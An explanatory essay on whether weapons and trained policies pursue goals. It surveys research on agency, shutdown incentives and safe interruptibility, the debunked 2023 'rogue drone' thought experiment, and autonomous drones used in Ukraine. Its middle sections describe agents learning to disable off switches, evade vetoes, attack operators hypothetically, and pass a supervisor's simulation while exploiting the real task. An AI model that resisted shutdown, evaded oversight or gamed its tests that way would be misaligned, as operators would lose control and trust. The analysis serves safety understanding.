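A passive tool neither acts nor adapts. An example is software that runs the same calculation on every satellite image and prints a list of possible missile launchers. An adaptive agent does both. For example, a drone whose usual route was jammed might try others until it reached the target. A mine acts without adapting, while a chess program adapts but doesn't act on anything outside the game. Similarly, planning software might search for the set of strikes that would destroy the most launchers, but then output the plan for an officer instead of carrying it out.

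Some disputes over whether weapons are "only tools" arise because people confuse whether a weapon acts without human approval with whether it pursues goals. A manufacturer who calls a missile only a tool may mean that it has no aims of its own, while a critic who disagrees may mean that nobody approves its final dive, and both can be right. Engineers can usually tell whether a system acts without approval by tracing where its output goes. It is harder to establish whether the system adapts to reach an outcome, and researchers have proposed several tests.

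### Predicting a missile by its goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several stances for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics. Taking the design stance means assuming that the thing works as its makers intended. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as having beliefs and goals, and expecting it to do whatever would serve those goals if the beliefs were true. Dennett held that people are justified in taking the intentional stance whenever it helps them predict behaviour, even if the thing is a machine with nothing like a human mind.

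A heat-seeking missile clearly qualifies as pursuing a goal. Its seeker measures the direction of a hot source, usually an aircraft's engine, and how fast that direction is rotating. If the direction stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile and the aircraft will collide. The guidance computer therefore turns the missile at a fixed multiple of the direction's rate of rotation, typically three to five. A pilot who knows none of this can still predict that the missile will follow when the aircraft turns, by assuming its goal is to hit the aircraft. As early as 1943, Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, and two colleagues gave a target-seeking torpedo as an example of a machine with a purpose.

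The pilot's prediction fails when the aircraft drops a flare. Many older missiles turn towards the flare because it is hotter, which makes no sense for something that wants to hit the aircraft. Saying instead that the missile wants the hottest thing in view fixes the description, but does little more than restate how the missile works. Similarly, "it is looking for tanks" is a good guide to what the image-guided drone will do while it circles, but predicting its strike on the tractor requires saying that it wants whatever its software labels as an armoured vehicle.

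The stance is more useful for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself to increase that reward. The policy is the resulting rule for turning observations into actions. Nobody wrote that rule, and it may consist of millions of numbers that no engineer can read, so the design stance helps little. The best way to predict what an interceptor drone will do may be to suppose that its policy is trying to achieve whatever was rewarded in training. This supposition is useful partly because observers don't understand the numbers.

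*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents a way to calculate which stance to take. It describes a "device" by its mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimises, then uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour. The paper tests this method on the paths of an object in a small grid world. For the missile, both descriptions predict nearly the same flight, so the result would depend heavily on the probability assigned to each description beforehand.

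Other researchers doubt that there is a fact about whether a system really has goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) belongs to a research programme on "as-if" agency, which studies systems as simple as thermostats even if, as sceptics say, they only behave as if they were agents. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. If this is right, asking whether the missile really has a goal is unproductive. The narrower question a commander needs answered is whether the weapon would do anything unexpected to keep its goal achievable.

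### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test that comes closer to this. It defines an agent roughly as something that would choose its actions by a different rule if those actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would not change if somebody widened the pipe. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit does qualify, since it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

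In their worked example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, and it slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, the two results swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will start choosing left. That change in its rule is the evidence that it was choosing right to get the cheese. The mouse needs the chance to learn because an agent cannot adapt to a change it cannot detect.

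Suppose a technician crosses two wires in the missile, so that a command to turn left makes it turn right. The guidance computer would keep sending the same commands, and the missile would veer away from its target. The missile responds to where the target is but not to what its own commands do, so by this test it is not an agent. The image-guided drone also fails the test, because it would still dive if faulty warheads meant that its dives no longer destroyed anything.

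A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually fails the test too, once its developers have frozen it. Kenton and colleagues note that most such policies would behave differently only if somebody retrained them in a changed environment. However, a policy trained on thousands of simulated drones with different faults may be able to identify its own drone's fault from the first seconds of flight and compensate. A policy that keeps learning in service could also adapt. Passing the test is not in itself alarming. Some flight-control software passes because it estimates how an aircraft responds to its controls and compensates for a damaged wing, but its only goal is to stay on course.

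The result changes if one counts the process that created the system as part of it. If a heater were rewired to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adjust, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the thermostat and its creation process together as an agent, and do the same for a reinforcement-learning policy and its training. They consider this an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them.

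Designed systems differ in who or what adapts them, which answers the possible objection that this reasoning makes an agent of anything with a designer, even a landmine. When air forces began to drop flares, missile engineers added ways to tell a flare from an engine, and at each step a person decided what to change and could have refused. In reinforcement learning, an automatic procedure makes the changes and keeps whatever raises the reward, including behavior that no engineer would have approved. Once training ends, the fixed policy may be no more of an agent than the missile is, but nobody has examined each of its learned behaviors.

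Kenton and colleagues also warn that the answer depends on which variables one includes. If the model omits a decision but includes its effects, those effects look like decisions. An analyst who leaves the missile's engineers out of the model may attribute to the missile a choice that an engineer made years earlier.

### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a score instead of a yes or no. Following Dennett, they ask how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG:

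MEG = max over *q* of E [ Σ ( log *q*(*D* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *D* is a decision, *s* is what the system observes before making it, and *n* is the number of options. *q* is a model of how something with the goal would behave. For every achievable level of success, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that reaches that level, so that imperfect agents count too. They then pick the model that best predicts what the system does. E is the average over what the system actually does, and Σ sums over its decisions.

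In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of its predictions is −0.50. A model that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 averages −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese would score the maximum, 0.69.

A drone that faces a tank and a tractor, and attacks the tank four times in five, also scores 0.19 for the goal of hitting tanks. It scores 0.69 for the goal of hitting whatever its software labels a tank, because it always attacks the object with that label. A heat-seeking missile that turns towards the hotter of two sources 95 per cent of the time scores about 0.49 for the goal of reaching heat. If one source is always an aircraft and the other a hotter flare, the missile also scores 0.49 for the goal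 of hitting the aircraft, although it nearly always misses. The formula counts reliable failure as equally strong evidence of a goal as reliable success, because neither is likely to happen by accident. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to distinguish the two can add a minus sign to the score for failure.

Even a landmine gets a positive score for the goal of harming whoever is there. Suppose there is a weight on the plate in half of the trials. With a weight present, something that had this goal would explode, and the mine does. With no weight, exploding would achieve nothing, so the goal gives the model no basis for predicting whether the mine will explode. The mine therefore scores about 0.35, half the maximum. Kenton and colleagues' test avoids this result because the mine would not change its behaviour if, for example, its explosive were replaced with sand.

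The total also grows with the number of decisions. A missile that makes 200 left-or-right corrections has a maximum total of 200 × log 2, or about 139. A chess program that chooses among 35 moves on each of 40 turns has a maximum of 40 × log 35, or about 142. The two systems have little else in common, so the total is a poor guide to how sophisticated or dangerous a system is.

The score is zero for any outcome that a system's decisions cannot affect. If a program produces target lists that nobody reads, it scores zero for targets destroyed, however accurate the lists are. Once officers begin to act on the lists, the score may rise even though the program has not changed. A passive tool can therefore look more goal-directed only because people trust it.

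Policies trained by reinforcement learning are the easiest case, because the calculation requires running different policies in the system's environment, and their developers already have a simulator. MacDermott and colleagues tested the calculation in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and a wind that pushes the agent off course 30 per cent of the time. As they mixed more random moves into a good policy, its score fell towards zero. The score for the official goal also fell when they widened the goal from one square to as many as four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. By the same reasoning, a drone that hits a tank in a field crowded with tanks gives little evidence of its goal.

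These were small experiments, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the calculation may be unworkable for large systems. A low score can also mean that the investigators measured the wrong thing. The score describes behaviour under the test conditions, so two nearly identical policies can score very differently if one early move takes them to different places. This is a serious gap for a weapon, because its enemy will try to create conditions that no tester thought of.

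### Why a goal might make a machine resist shutdown

The best-known worry about goal-directed machines is that people could not switch them off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot, built without special precautions, "will resist being turned off", break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. He chose the robot as an example that sounds harmless. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he also used it to answer Ron Arkin, who had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish the subject were chess machines. Omohundro replied that even chess robots could do harm. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) argued more briefly that a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because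 it plays none while it is off.

Bostrom (2012) generalized the claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means, such as staying in operation, help with such a wide range of final goals that many different intelligent agents would adopt them. To have a reason to stay in operation, a machine needs only a goal that it cannot reach once it is off, not hostility or a fear of death.

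Omohundro was describing a robot whose model of the world includes itself and its switch. A chess program considers only positions on the board, so it cannot consider being unplugged, and its harmlessness is not a counterexample to his argument.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a version of the thesis for simplified worlds with a finite number of states, in which an agent's reward depends on the state it is in. They define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, a state the agent cannot leave has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. If the agent could settle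 there or in any of 99 other states, all with different rewards, shutdown would have the highest reward in one out of a hundred of the possible ways to assign those rewards to the states. So for most goals, an agent that maximises its average reward over unlimited time avoids shutdown, and Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, "if physically possible".

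The proof covers perfect policies in worlds that the agent can fully observe, and no weapon meets those conditions. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes the requirement of a perfect policy and extends the result to any decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the thesis with decision theory and supports it only in part. Gallow found that agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving their desires.

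But weapon makers do not pick goals at random, so a result about most goals may not hold for the one they choose. A loitering munition succeeds by destroying itself, so its goal does not require long-term survival, though it would still succeed more often if nobody recalled it before it reached a target. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but argue that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find.

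A weapon needs three things to resist being stopped. It needs some representation of being stopped, at least in the weak sense that its inputs differ when an operator is about to intervene. It needs an action that affects whether the intervention succeeds. And its training or planning must reward that action.

A heat-seeking missile meets none of these conditions. The crew of the image-guided drone may be able to recall it by radio, but the recall goes straight to the flight computer, and the recognition software receives only images. Whether a policy trained by reinforcement learning meets the conditions depends on the simulator. If the simulated world contains no operator, training has never rewarded the policy for avoiding one. If developers add recall messages to make the training more realistic, and the mission score drops whenever a recall arrives, the policy meets the first condition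 and perhaps the third. The answer then depends on what the policy can do to avoid recalls. A planner built on a language model would meet the first condition more easily, since its training text includes descriptions of off switches.

### A drone and its vetoes

A simple example shows how an incentive to ignore the operator can arise. A simulated drone scores 1 point for each of 10 targets it destroys, and its operator vetoes 4 of them. If the drone obeys, it scores 6. Suppose it can also ignore the vetoes, for example by switching off its receiver, for a penalty of 1 point. It then destroys all 10 targets and scores 9. A learning program that tries both options will learn to ignore the vetoes because that scores higher, even if it has no concept of disobedience.

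Now let each vetoed strike cost 2 points. Ignoring the vetoes earns 10 − 1 − 8 = 1, and obeying is better again.

| What the drone can do | Score with no penalty | Score if each vetoed strike costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the vetoes | 6 | 6 |
| Ignore them, at a cost of 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Attempt all ten when no action can defeat a veto | 6 | 6 |

If an operator issues *v* vetoes, and the drone loses *c* points for getting round them and *f* points for each vetoed strike, it scores higher by ignoring the vetoes whenever *v*(1 − *f*) is greater than *c*. With four vetoes and *c* = 1, any penalty above 0.75 points per strike deters this. But a penalty works only if somebody records the violation. If the penalty is 2 points and the scoring system catches a fraction *r* of the vetoed strikes, the average penalty is 2*r*, and the drone still scores higher by disobeying as long as *r* is below 0.375.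 An operator who sees only one violation in three would therefore be training the drone to ignore vetoes.

The arrangement in the last row of the table is the safest. If the veto opens a switch in the firing circuit and the drone has no way to close it, the drone scores 6 whether it accepts the vetoes or tries to fire at all ten. Defying a veto earns no extra reward in training, so the drone has no incentive to do it, and no one has to catch or penalize violations.

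It is easy to overlook an action, though. Even if the drone cannot defeat a veto, it could avoid receiving one by striking before the operator has time to respond, or by flying behind a hill where the radio signal is weak. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, distinguish two ways a learner may come to evade intervention. It can steer towards situations where the supervisor has less influence, as the drone behind the hill does, or it can adjust its behaviour to avoid triggering the intervention. For example, a drone might learn to report its targets in whatever way draws the fewest vetoes.

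### Learners that ignore the off switch

Penalties and firing circuits do not change how a machine learns. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that do not teach a machine to avoid interruption. They imagine a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a person then has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. Because the robot treats these interruptions as part of its task, it learns that going outside often earns nothing. It therefore stays in and sorts boxes, though its owner wanted it to carry boxes in and nobody trained it to avoid being shut down.

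"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes overriding a robot's actions from within, as if it had decided on its own to follow a different policy for a while, and requiring it to learn as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it still learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions.

Whether an operator's interruptions bias what an agent learns depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available next. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If an operator forces that next action to be a poor one, Sarsa lowers its estimates for the actions that led to it, while Q-learning does not. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible,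 given enough exploration, and that Sarsa is not, but becomes so with a small change to its rule.

They illustrate the problem with a choice between two routes. The first gives 1 point per step, worth 2 in total after discounting, but operators may interrupt the agent along it. The second gives 0.9 per step, worth 1.8 in total, and is never interrupted. If operators interrupt the first route at least half the time, it is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that takes interruptions into account switches to the second. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) applies the same definition to several agents learning at once, a case relevant to swarms, where interruptions can change the joint policy the agents learn.

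Langlois and Everitt compared four algorithms in an off-switch test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). An agent crosses a small grid to reach a goal, a supervisor may stop it on the way, and a button off the direct path disables the supervisor's switch. Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa that ignores overrides did not learn to press the button. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolutionary method, which keeps the policies that earn the most reward, did. The agents faced the same choice as the toy drone, and both outcomes occurred in the same environment.

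In a second experiment, a supervisor first simulated the agent's behaviour and stopped the agent in the real task if the simulated version exploited a flaw in the reward. In all 100 training runs, the evolutionary method found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. The two safer algorithms exploited the flaw in both the simulation and the real task, so the supervisor caught them every time, which makes them easier to correct. An armed force that used its acceptance test in training could get a weapon that has learned to pass the test.

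The safer methods showed a drawback in a third environment, where the agent could drink whisky that made its later moves erratic. Each algorithm either took account of interference with its actions or did not, so those that left the off switch alone drank the whisky, and those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. An air force wants a drone to avoid enemy fire and jamming but not its own crew's recall order, and a learning algorithm may treat all three as obstacles to scoring. Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer can get an agent to avoid the whisky and leave the switch alone by treating one kind of interference as part of the environment and the other as an override, but the designer has to do this deliberately.

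Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search algorithms, which adjust a policy directly, are easy to make safe. They also noted that the difficulty is greatest when an agent keeps learning while people interrupt it. If developers freeze a policy before delivery, it cannot learn from its users' interventions, but it keeps any behavior it learned in training.

### The "rogue drone" of 2023

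In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that turned on its operator. As PolitiFact recounts it, the drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human giving the final instruction. Its training had reinforced a preference for destroying the sites, so when the operator said no, the drone attacked the operator. After further training not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it.

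No such simulation took place. The story spread widely, under headlines such as The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test*, before the society corrected its account on 2 June. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reports that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to run it to see the point.

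The story is therefore not evidence of how any drone behaves. It is coherent as a thought experiment because it meets every condition of the shutdown argument. The imagined drone can tell that a veto comes from its operator, it can attack the operator or the tower, and its score rises when it does. The second half of the story also correctly shows that penalizing one way around a veto leaves the others just as rewarding. A designer who adds penalties one at a time has to think of every way around the veto before the system finds it.

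But someone would have to build those features into the simulator. If the operator and the tower exist only outside the simulated world, the drone can't attack them. The story also depends on what the drone may do when it receives no instruction. If it may fire unless the operator objects, silencing the operator in the toy case raises the score from 6 to as much as 10. If it needs a person's approval for each strike, as PolitiFact's mention of a final human instruction suggests, killing the operator or cutting the link leaves it with no approvals and a score of zero. To score more points under that rule, the drone would have to keep the operator alive and connected, and its remaining incentive would be to obtain approvals that the operator should not give.

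## What deployed weapons decide for themselves

In Colonel Hamilton's imagined story, the operator could veto the drone's strikes. In Ukraine, both sides jam radio signals, so many attack drones lose contact with their operators before they strike, and some carry no radio at all. What such a drone decides for itself depends on its software and on how much a person decided before launch.

### From camera frame to strike

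Software can take over at two points. In the more common arrangement, target lock, the operator marks a vehicle on the video feed. If the link then fails, the software follows the vehicle until impact. In the other, the drone flies to an area where nobody has chosen a target, and the software finds one. The drone in the tractor example works the second way, and its software repeats the same steps many times a second.

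1. The camera delivers a frame, which for the computer is a grid of numbers recording brightness and colour.
2. An object detector, a neural network that developers trained on thousands of labelled pictures, draws boxes around parts of the frame. It gives each box a class, such as "armoured vehicle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The software discards every box that scores below a threshold, say 0.7.
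4. A tracker compares the remaining boxes with those in earlier frames and works out which ones show the same object. An object usually has to appear in several frames before it counts as a candidate.
5. If there are several candidates, a rule picks one. It may pick the highest score, the nearest object, or whatever comes first on a list of priorities.
6. Terminal guidance keeps correcting the drone's course so that it collides with the chosen object, and a fuse sets off the warhead.

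In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the computer compares camera images with examples loaded earlier and steers towards a match, but doesn't understand the situation as an operator does. A modern detector usually doesn't store the examples themselves. Training uses them to set millions of parameters, so an engineer can't look up the picture that made a tractor mistakenly score 0.8.

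A detector's score can be read as the probability that its label is right only if the developers have checked it against results, and their check holds only for scenes like the ones they used. A detector trained without images of burnt-out buses may still give one a score of 0.9 for "armoured vehicle".

The tracker removes random errors but leaves those that persist from frame to frame. If random noise produces a false box in one frame out of a thousand, a camera that takes 30 frames a second will yield one about every 33 seconds. Requiring a detection in five consecutive frames would practically eliminate these errors, because five independent errors would coincide only once in 10¹⁵ times. But a tractor misclassified in the first frame will probably be misclassified in the next four, because it looks much the same in each.

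Before launch, people set the classes of target, the threshold, the rule for choosing among candidates, the search area and the time limit. They also set what happens when time runs out, such as a harmless crash or a dive onto a fallback coordinate. The weapon selects which object to hit, and therefore exactly where and when the warhead explodes. None of the six steps includes a search for bystanders unless the developers have added people as a class and a rule to break off the attack when a person appears.

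### Moving the threshold

Suppose the drone searches an area with 10 armoured vehicles and 100 other vehicles, and gets a good view of all of them. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Armoured vehicles that pass | Armoured vehicles missed | Other vehicles that pass | Share of candidates that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 20 | 69% |
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 38% |
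| 0.9 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 17% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 19 of the 20 false candidates but also loses four real ones. No setting eliminates both kinds of error, because a tank under camouflage netting may score lower than a tractor in plain view. The choice depends on how much each error matters to the person who sets the threshold. An army that launches cheap drones by the hundred at a front line where it expects no civilians has a reason to set the threshold low.

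The same setting also does worse when targets are rare. If eight of the ten armoured vehicles drive away, a threshold of 0.9 will on average let through one real target and one false one. About half of the strikes will then hit false targets, even though the software is unchanged. A commander who knows only that the drone passed its tests cannot tell that the error rate has risen.

Defenders can lower the score of a real target too. In Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. This may save a propane tank, but a drone that no longer recognises it may attack something else that passes the threshold.

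### The Harpy and the SGR-A1

The Harpy chooses its own target without a camera. It uses a receiver to detect radar pulses, and its crew decides before launch which kinds of radar it should look for and where. There is little dispute that it selects targets by itself, because it is designed to. Radar pulses make a better target profile than the outline of a vehicle, because few civilian objects emit signals like those of a missile battery. But the receiver can't detect whether the radar is in an empty field or beside a clinic.

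South Korea's SGR-A1 is a fixed machine gun that Samsung Techwin developed in the 2000s to guard the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It detects people with cameras and can challenge them for a password. Recognition is relatively simple because nobody is supposed to be in the zone, but the cameras cannot show whether a person is attacking, defecting or lost.

Accounts differ on whether the gun can fire by itself. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported in 2007 that it had an automatic mode in which it could decide to fire, although a Samsung engineer told the magazine that a human should make that decision. In 2010 a company spokesman said that the gun could detect people automatically but could not automatically fire at them. Both accounts could be true if the company removed the mode or never delivered it. The gun is evidence that engineers could build a weapon that fires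 by itself, but not that an army has let one do so, because no public record shows it shooting anyone on its own.

### Kargu-2, Spiderweb and the V2U

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter with a warhead. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Libyan government forces had used such drones in 2020 against a rival army's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The panel described the drones as lethal autonomous weapons that could attack without a data connection to an operator. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that the drone acted autonomously and says a human operator carries out its precision strikes from beginning to end.

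The panel described what the weapon could do but did not document a specific strike in which the software chose the victim. The lack of a data link doesn't show that the software chose the target, since a drone on target lock also keeps flying without one. *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, from the Ukrainian news site Главком, notes that the UN report also did not confirm any deaths from autonomous use.

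In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled quadcopters into Russia on trucks and attacked several airfields. Ukraine reported hitting 41 aircraft. According to УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, Ukraine also said that some drones lost their signal, continued along a planned route with the help of AI, and armed their warheads automatically when they detected targets. Noah Tan's article in Just Security emphasises the role of the operators, who selected the final groups of targets on their screens, while the software could identify and prioritise targets within those groups.

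Both accounts may be accurate for different drones. If an operator marked a bomber before the link failed, the software only had to finish the attack. If the link failed earlier, the software may have picked the bomber from a row of parked aircraft, although people had chosen the airfield and the kind of target. Ukraine is the source for what happened on board, and footage of a burning bomber cannot show whether an operator or the software picked it.

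The evidence on Russia's V2U, a loitering munition in combat use since February 2025, comes mainly from wreckage. Ukrainian military intelligence took one apart and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots, on a Chinese circuit board. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* reports that the drones lacked the parts an operator would need to control them. It also lists independent target selection and coordinated group flight using visual markings among the behaviours seen in battle.

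Investigators could see that the parts were missing, but target selection is inferred from how the drones flew, because an observer on the ground cannot tell whether a drone has just recognised a lorry or its crew stored the lorry's position before launch. Together, the computer, the missing link and the repeated attacks are fairly strong evidence that the software chooses some of the targets, but they provide little evidence of how often it chooses well.

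### The "Terminator" test

New Scientist reported on 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers with no human involved in choosing the targets. The claim comes from one person, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event that the Ukrainian embassy in Britain organised.

According to Главком, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. They then switched to "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their recognition software detected. The operators had no video and could not intervene. Afterwards, crews flew piloted drones over the area. The test's victims were "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to a quote in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*.

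There is no video of the attack. According to *Potrjeno* (2026), a Slovenian account, the Ukrainians concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the soldiers partly because the scene resembled other deaths from Ukrainian drones. That resemblance is weak evidence, because ordinary drones kill soldiers on that front every day, although it would not be surprising if ten armed drones with such orders hit somebody. Kokhanovskyy also said that the drones did not belong to his company, so it is unclear how much he saw himself. The date is uncertain too. "Two years ago" points to mid-2024, but Главком places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, which fits the summer of 2023 better.

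Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and officially bans AI from the last stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment took no part, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator involved. Neither the ban nor his account rules out a single test. Kokhanovskyy said the ban was why nobody had used the method on a large scale, and that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax it.

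### The antenna-less drone in Zaporizhzhia

The Russian case of July 2026 has better physical evidence. The Molniya is a cheap plywood aircraft that can fly up to 40 kilometres and normally needs an operator and a radio link, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). Around the end of June, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya with no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility. On 3 July he warned that Russia had begun using the AI version on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (2026).

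Three days later a Molniya exploded near a petrol station in the city and killed three civilians. The Insider names them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The New York Times carried out the first-hand investigation, interviewing Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for an operator link. The data was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine terrain images, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. They concluded that an operator had sent the drone to the petrol station, where it chose a final target by itself, probably a propane tank.

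The drone had no antenna and there was no radio traffic, so nobody could have steered it in its last seconds. That does not prove that it chose its target, since a cruise missile can also fly to stored coordinates without an operator. The target classes in the code distinguish the two cases, but the public has to rely on the Ukrainian experts for those. The reporters photographed modules inside two other drones, not the one that killed the three people.

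Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its modules. It told Tom's Hardware that they are consumer products, not designed for military use and not available in Russia, but its reply did not address how the drone worked. According to Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*, an earlier Molniya apparently carried a different computer, the FlyCore FC-202. Russia may therefore be testing more than one version. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports a Russian denial. In *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026), Life.ru, which Russia's digital ministry helps to fund, had already presented the antenna-less drone as an advance by the country's arms industry.

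Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. They died because the drone failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near where they were sheltering below. Even software that recognised propane tanks perfectly would not have prevented this. People had made the most important choice, to attack a petrol station in a city, before the drone took off.

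### Why the same drone can fly with or without approval

As with the Altius drone, a weapon's hardware rarely determines how much it decides for itself. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade have said that the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can pick a particular target out of a whole base. It can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). A single line of software after step 5 may determine whether the drone waits for an operator's approval or dives. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 were designed to do less on their own. They could pursue a selected target after losing their link, but people flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive.

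Jamming increases the number of strikes a crew loses by waiting for approval. Suppose a crew launches 100 drones, each finds a possible target, and jamming cuts 60 of the links before the operator can answer. If the drones need approval, those 60 can't attack. If they may attack without it, and their software identifies targets correctly 80% of the time, the crew gets 48 more correct strikes and 12 more wrong ones. A commander short of ammunition may accept that, particularly in a place where nobody will count the wrong strikes.

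Drones that fly without a radio link are also harder to detect. Many drone detectors pick up the signals between a drone and its operator, so Beskrestnov warned that a detector "no longer saves you". Ukraine has to shoot these drones down, and has strung about 240 miles of netting in Zaporizhzhia. Autonomy could also let one operator run more drones, which appeals to an outnumbered army.

A force that faces jamming can still leave target selection to a person. With target lock, a drone needs a working link only until the operator has marked the target. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that target lock also helps with the Hornet, a strike drone that can lose its Starlink connection in a steep dive. Russia also flies drones on fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed but limit the drones' range. An aircraft can also navigate without satellites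 while people choose its target. The Tomahawk cruise missile was matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*.

Militaries also have practical reasons to keep an operator. An expert interviewed by UNN warned that a drone sent 200 kilometres by itself could develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians. Zhluktenko said that the systems now on the battlefield largely keep people in the loop. That may well be true of the Ukrainian drones he knows, but it is hard to reconcile with what investigators found in the Molniya and the V2U.

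### How many, and how soon

Beskrestnov has described Russian autonomous drones as both a mass deployment and an early test, but the two descriptions refer to partly different things. In tportal's *Upozorenje iz Ukrajine o opasnom oružju*, he says cameras that recognise a target and keep it in view are no longer unusual, and both sides have terminal guidance. Software that chooses a target and decides to attack, he says, was still in the first stages of combat testing. According to UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, by October he was reporting dozens of autonomous Molniya drones a day around Zaporizhzhia. It is unclear how many of these choose a target on board and how many only navigate without a radio link.

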